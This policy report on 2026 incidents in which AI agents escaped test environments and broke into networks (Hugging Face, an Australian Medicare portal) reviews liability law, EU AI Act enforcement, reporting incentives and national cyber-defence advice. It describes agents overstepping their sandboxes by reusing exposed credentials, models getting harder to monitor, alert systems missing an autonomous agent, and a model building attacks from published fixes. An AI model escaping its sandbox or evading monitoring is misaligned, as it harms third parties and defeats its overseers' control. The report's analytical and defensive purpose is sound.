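Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking a test network for open connections costs $5,000 and that a break-in would cost the victim $2 million. The check is worth making if the chance of a break-in is above 0.25%. Anthropic at first found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs have about a 2% chance of causing an incident, so the expected loss is about $42,000. Before 2026 a developer could have argued that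 nobody knew P was anywhere near that high, but each new incident makes that argument harder to defend.

The kind of loss the victim suffered may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim. Many US courts do not let a plaintiff recover financial losses through negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in and repair its systems, and a court might treat much of that cost as purely financial.

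Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. He told Tucker that this was "probably a decent framework", though he would not call the models tigers. US law is generally harder on tiger owners than his comparison implies, because an owner usually has to pay for the harm even if the cage was securely locked. A court that treated capable agents the same way would usually hold the developer liable even if it had been careful.

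It is unclear who, if anyone, is testing these arguments in court. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, says MIT Technology Review reported in September that Hugging Face had decided not to sue. Three weeks later, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) referred to a "Hugging Face lawsuit", so either someone else sued over the attack or Hugging Face sued after all.

The state AI laws carry modest penalties. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A break-in does not trigger these penalties by itself, because they apply to failures such as not filing a required report.

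SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, and this provision could matter more. An attorney general could try to build a case on the gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident. An official finding against OpenAI might trouble it more than the penalty, which would be small for a company of its size.

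Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, a problem that Sokhansanj (2026) describes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* and the Hawley–Murphy bill addresses. The bill's effect would depend on the mental state it requires. It would change little if prosecutors still had to prove that the operator meant to break in. If they only had to prove that the operator ignored an obvious risk, the events at OpenAI in early July would be a plausible case. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

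The AI Kill Switch Act would do less about the known incidents. Its co-author Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it in 2026 because of the agents' intrusions (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But OpenAI could already stop its tests, and on 27 June its staff decided not to. A duty to stop in defined circumstances would therefore have been more useful than a duty to have a switch. If Congress has not passed the two bills by early January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

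### The European Commission's questions

The Commission first used its enforcement powers under the AI Act in August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information about security, safety and copyright from leading developers, whom she did not name (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

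Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) stated on 14 October that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta also wrote of an investigation. In early December, however, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission is investigating in the everyday sense of asking questions and reading the answers, but it had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December or January.

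| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August | First requests to leading developers, on their general practices |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, after the AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient |
| November | Press report that the Commission wants further details from both |
| Early December | Commission still assessing the replies |

The Commission's questions had become more specific by November, when it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had found with GPT-6 Astra.

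Four months from first questions to a possible formal case is quick for a regulator, but at the rate AISI estimated in February, agents' time horizons would nearly double in that time. Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

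### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody released?

Any formal case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the tests. Virkkunen disagrees, at least in general terms. On 9 October she called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

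The exemption is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released when the attack on Hugging Face began. But only about 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol, so OpenAI could argue that the attack would have happened without those agents.

For the research model behind the other agents, the Commission has several possible arguments, none of them secure:

- **Risk assessment.** People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This makes the developer's conduct the issue and not the model's release, but the Commission would have to show that the duty applies before release.
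- **Real-world testing.** The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The agents did end up on real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape.
- **People's rights.** The Act's preamble excuses models used only for internal processes if they do not affect people's rights, and these agents used the credentials of 14 people. A preamble helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duties by itself.

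The wording gives the Commission a reasonable case about Sol but a doubtful one about the research model. This is awkward because the research model did most of the damage. If the exemption holds, a developer has fewer duties for a dangerous model it keeps in-house than for a less dangerous one it sells.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's first response to the Medicare breach was a public warning from the prime minister. A prosecution there would face much the same difficulty as one in the United States. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to attack anything, so intent would be even harder to prove than in the Hugging Face case. There was also little damage to claim for if OpenAI is right that the agent saw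 only aggregate statistics and file names, but Australian officials would depend on OpenAI's records to check that.

### Would sanctions make testing safer?

A sanction could lead developers to isolate their tests properly, or to run fewer tests and look less hard for break-ins. Which effect is larger depends mainly on what triggers the sanction.

If a regulator charged $10 million for every break-in, however careful the developer had been, each test run's expected cost would rise by about $213 at the rate of Anthropic's first three incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so the charge would more than double that cost, and a developer might respond by testing less. But a developer that removed 90% of the risk by closing stray connections would cut the expected charge to about $21 per run. Anthropic's incidents all depended on an open connection, so better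 isolation would probably be the cheaper response.

Penalizing only carelessness would discourage testing even less, because a developer that took proper precautions would owe nothing. But this approach needs an agreed standard of care. Without one, a company cannot know whether its precautions are enough, and a cautious legal department may prefer to cancel the test.

Lawsuits pose a greater financial risk to outside testers than to developers. Irregular built the exercises in which Anthropic's models broke out, and a lawsuit could name both companies. Anthropic could pay large damages far more easily than a small testing firm. If testers had to bear that risk alone, some might stop running realistic cyber tests, and the public would lose independent evidence. Developers could prevent this by agreeing to cover testers' liability, except where a tester had ignored agreed precautions.

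The larger danger is that Kajunju's argument could discourage disclosure. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can no longer claim that it did not know, but it can keep that defence for longer if it never looks.

A simple comparison shows how far penalties would have to differ to correct this. Let D be the penalty for a break-in that the company reports itself, H the penalty for one that it failed to report, and u the chance that outsiders discover it anyway. Silence costs the company u × H on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

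H > D / u

If outsiders would discover one in four unreported break-ins, the penalty for an unreported break-in must be more than four times the penalty for a reported one. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% is €600 million, so the penalty after prompt reporting would have to stay below €150 million. The higher penalty would also have to apply to companies that made no reasonable effort to look for break-ins, or not looking would become the safest choice.

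The chance that an intrusion is discovered if the company stays silent is hard to estimate, since Hugging Face noticed its intruders but some of Anthropic's victims did not. Staff may be the best source of reports, because they can see alerts and transcripts that victims don't. The AI Office now has a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If such reports raised the chance of discovery from one in four to one in two, the penalty for silence would need to be only twice the penalty for reporting, rather than four times.

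## Could stronger defences do what oversight of developers cannot?

A well-defended network resists intruders whichever model they use. Better security therefore also helps against open-weight models, stolen accounts and agents that escape from a test, which developers' release rules can't fully control. Several security specialists argue that established security practices, if required by rules, would manage most of the risk from AI agents. Basic precautions would stop many attacks, but fixing security flaws is slow, and many organisations lack the staff to do it.

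### The case for established practice

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the views of four such specialists. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the summer's break-ins seriously, but thinks talk of doom distracts businesses from protecting their systems. Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, wants companies to monitor what agents do, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He accepts that these controls would make agents somewhat slower and less capable.

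The break-ins support the case for stronger defences. Martin reports that in most of them the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Victims could have closed that route by cancelling the credentials in time, whatever the developer had done.

The other two specialists mainly dispute extreme predictions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the botnet would work, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, rejected the idea that a frontier model could copy itself across the internet, because such a model needs machines that "are functionally supercomputers".

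Tait's argument is a good answer to the fear that nobody could switch off an escaped model. It is less relevant to the break-ins of 2026, because an agent can attack a distant network while its model stays on the developer's servers. Smaller open-weight models can also run on much less powerful machines.

Some of Johnson's sources also criticised the lack of federal oversight and of truly independent review, so not all of them treat defence as a replacement for oversight. Hartman's measures apply to AI developers as well as to their potential victims, since OpenAI's test network needed monitoring and tight permissions as much as any company's. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much effort to spend on restricting models and how much on protecting the systems they might attack.

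### What the NCSC asks organisations to do

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news article on the post, sets out its three priorities:

- **Systems connected to the internet.** Organisations should disconnect whatever does not need to be online. They should know what remains, watch it for signs of a break-in, and be able to isolate and restore it. They should install security fixes "within hours (rather than days)".
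- **Old systems.** If an organisation cannot scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, it should plan to replace or remove it. Until then, it should assume that an attacker may already be inside.
- **Everything else.** Staff should log in with passkeys, which replace passwords, or with a second proof of identity where passkeys are impossible. Organisations should also keep tested backups, practise their response to an incident and remove unsupported software.

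Disconnecting systems comes first because each system left online is another that could miss an urgent fix. Suppose a company has 200 systems on the internet and each independently has a 99% chance of receiving a fix in time. The chance that all 200 receive it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the company disconnects 180 of them, the chance that the remaining 20 all receive it is about 82%. To match that with all 200 online, the company would have to raise each system's chance from 99% to 99.9%.

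The NCSC acknowledges that little of this advice is new. It also warns against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK business networks, especially those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. Rules requiring those standards would therefore target the weakest networks.

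However, meeting a standard may not be enough. Although Zero Energy followed many good practices, the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, with no security team to stop them. The NCSC expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

Organisations may have little time to prepare. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027. At that lag, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and March 2027.

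### Evidence that the same models help defenders

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes a two-week effort to use frontier models to find errors in the set-up of its own cloud research platform. The team worked on a separate copy that contained no real data but had the same weaknesses and defences as the live platform. The team assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

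| Method | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Read the platform's source code and reported weaknesses | The most reports of serious flaws, many of them exaggerated or unusable |
| Automated probing | Worked alone in the copy, trying to reach forbidden data | Found a hidden route to other users' data |
| Human-led testing | Proposed actions for a security researcher to approve, and searched further while the researcher followed up leads | Found the same weakness |

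The hidden route required five steps. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI fixed the problem and several others.

Code review was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered. Some reported flaws were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the system already covered some of the others. A small organisation could afford the tokens but might have nobody able to judge the results.

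The study is good evidence that current models can find real flaws that staff have missed. It doesn't show how large the advantage is, because AISI did not count the flaws or compare the models with human testers working alone.

The exercise also tested whether AISI's monitoring would notice an intruder. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system caught some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The NCSC's expectation that defenders can detect such attacks may therefore hold mainly for organisations with good monitoring.

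Published results from developers' early-access programmes provide less evidence of how well the models work. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to another 150 organisations in June, but the number of members does not show how many flaws they have fixed. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a campaign in which more than 250 people used OpenAI's latest cyber models to find, check and fix the company's own flaws. OpenAI cautions that fixes recorded as complete have not necessarily been independently verified. The size of the team suggests that repair still takes a lot of human work.

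OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages: they can give agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers have open-weight models of similar ability. The first advantage is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can read too, and for organisations that buy programs without seeing the code. The second is temporary, and a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that these abilities will spread beyond any single model. It argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or insider access.

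### Why repair is slower than discovery

An attacker's agent usually gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded, because the attack either works or fails. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist whose argument Martin reports, points out that defenders often don't. They also work on systems that people are using, so a faulty update can cut off a company's remote access, while a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

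Chismon suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent that summarises threat reports for an analyst is a sensible first use, since a mistake is easy to correct. He does not think organisations can yet rely on agents to defend them. His caution carries some weight because the NCSC is building a system, Cyber Shield, in which agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

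Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview was given such fixes and built complete attacks on 18 of 41 browser flaws. An attacker who can do the same threatens every organisation that has not installed the fix, so the NCSC has good reason to ask for updates within hours.

But hurried updates carry their own risk. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA to the rush to patch flaws, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026). An organisation has to compare the cost of updating too soon with the cost of waiting. If an untested update causes an outage with probability q, an outage costs O, testing takes T days, and each day of delay carries a probability r of a break-in that costs L, then updating at once is cheaper when

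q × O < r × T × L

Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, an expected cost of $10,000. Five days of testing would prevent the outage, but each day carries a 0.05% chance of a $2 million break-in, so the expected cost of waiting is $5,000 and the organisation should test first. If AI agents triple the daily risk of a break-in, the expected cost of waiting rises to $15,000 and the organisation should update at once. When attackers are faster, it can therefore make sense to accept more outages, though a hospital, where an outage may endanger patients, might still have to wait.

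Many organisations also have years of postponed maintenance to catch up on. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells them to expect a wave of fixes for this backlog, which it calls "decades of technical debt". NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Some old equipment will never receive a fix because its maker no longer supports it.

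According to TechInformed, hospitals, schools, water utilities and local authorities often can't run frontier cyber models themselves. OpenAI's plan for reaching them relies partly on outside firms that manage security for many clients. This could spread scarce expertise, but it also makes those firms attractive targets, since a criminal who breaks into one may reach all its clients. Similarly, the ShinyHunters affiliate took data from roughly 200 customers of a single software provider.

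Even Britain, whose government runs some of the best public tests of AI agents, has been slow to prepare. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a breach of the country's defences was "likely" (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). A month later, Kelly (2026) reported in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* that MPs and a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations.

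### Two programmes for stronger defence

OpenAI and Carnegie Europe, a think tank, both want governments to do more for defence, but they would start in different places.

| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Carnegie Europe, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Governments in general | The EU |
| Main proposals | Security duties for developers, hosts, deployers and users, and advanced AI for defenders | Real-time monitoring, investment in AI defences, and less dependence on US frontier models |
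| Main concern | Attackers will soon have similar tools | Agents are outpacing rules written for human attackers |
| What the author could gain | Customers for its security products, and wider sharing of responsibility | Influence over EU policy |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can have better AI than most attackers. OpenAI wants governments to require everyone who builds, hosts, deploys or uses advanced models to secure the systems they control. That proposal goes further than its April plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which mainly described what OpenAI itself would do.

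The duty on hosts, the companies that run models on their servers for others, may be the most useful addition. A host could watch for attacks that use open-weight models, which the models' developers cannot do. Many users have to rent the expensive machines that the largest open-weight models need. The duty would help less with smaller models, which attackers can run on their own equipment.

A legal duty on users is harder to justify without funding. OpenAI itself lists "underfunded maintenance" among the long-standing problems, and the duty wouldn't give a small hospital more engineers. The duty could also help a developer whose agent breaks in, because the developer could argue that the victim had failed to protect itself.

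OpenAI has a commercial interest in this programme. In August, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that OpenAI was putting its cyber models into security firms' products. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for essential services. The subsidy could help organisations that cannot pay, and could later turn some of them into paying customers. But the blueprint would place duties on OpenAI too.

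Many security companies share this interest. Guerrero-Saade's employer, SentinelOne, signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter hosted by OpenAI. Anthropic and many other sellers of AI or security products signed it too, as did banks and Hugging Face, which have their own systems to protect. The letter's advice may well be sound, but governments should be careful about letting sellers decide which products count as adequate protection.

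Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote before the attack on Hugging Face. They begin with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled some 1.5 million accounts. A database error exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. They argue that tracing who is responsible for an agent's actions becomes much harder at this scale.

Their call for real-time monitoring fits the speed of recent attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so even a report due within 24 hours could arrive after an intrusion had finished. But monitoring on this scale would need rules on whose traffic officials may inspect, and staff who can act on an alert at any hour.

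The case for depending less on US models became stronger in June, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A European organisation that relied on either model for defence would have lost it through no fault of its own. Developing European alternatives would take time and money, and European AI companies would be among the main beneficiaries. An open-weight model is a quicker substitute, and no government can switch off a downloaded copy. But AISI estimates it would be four to six months behind the frontier, and attackers could download it too.
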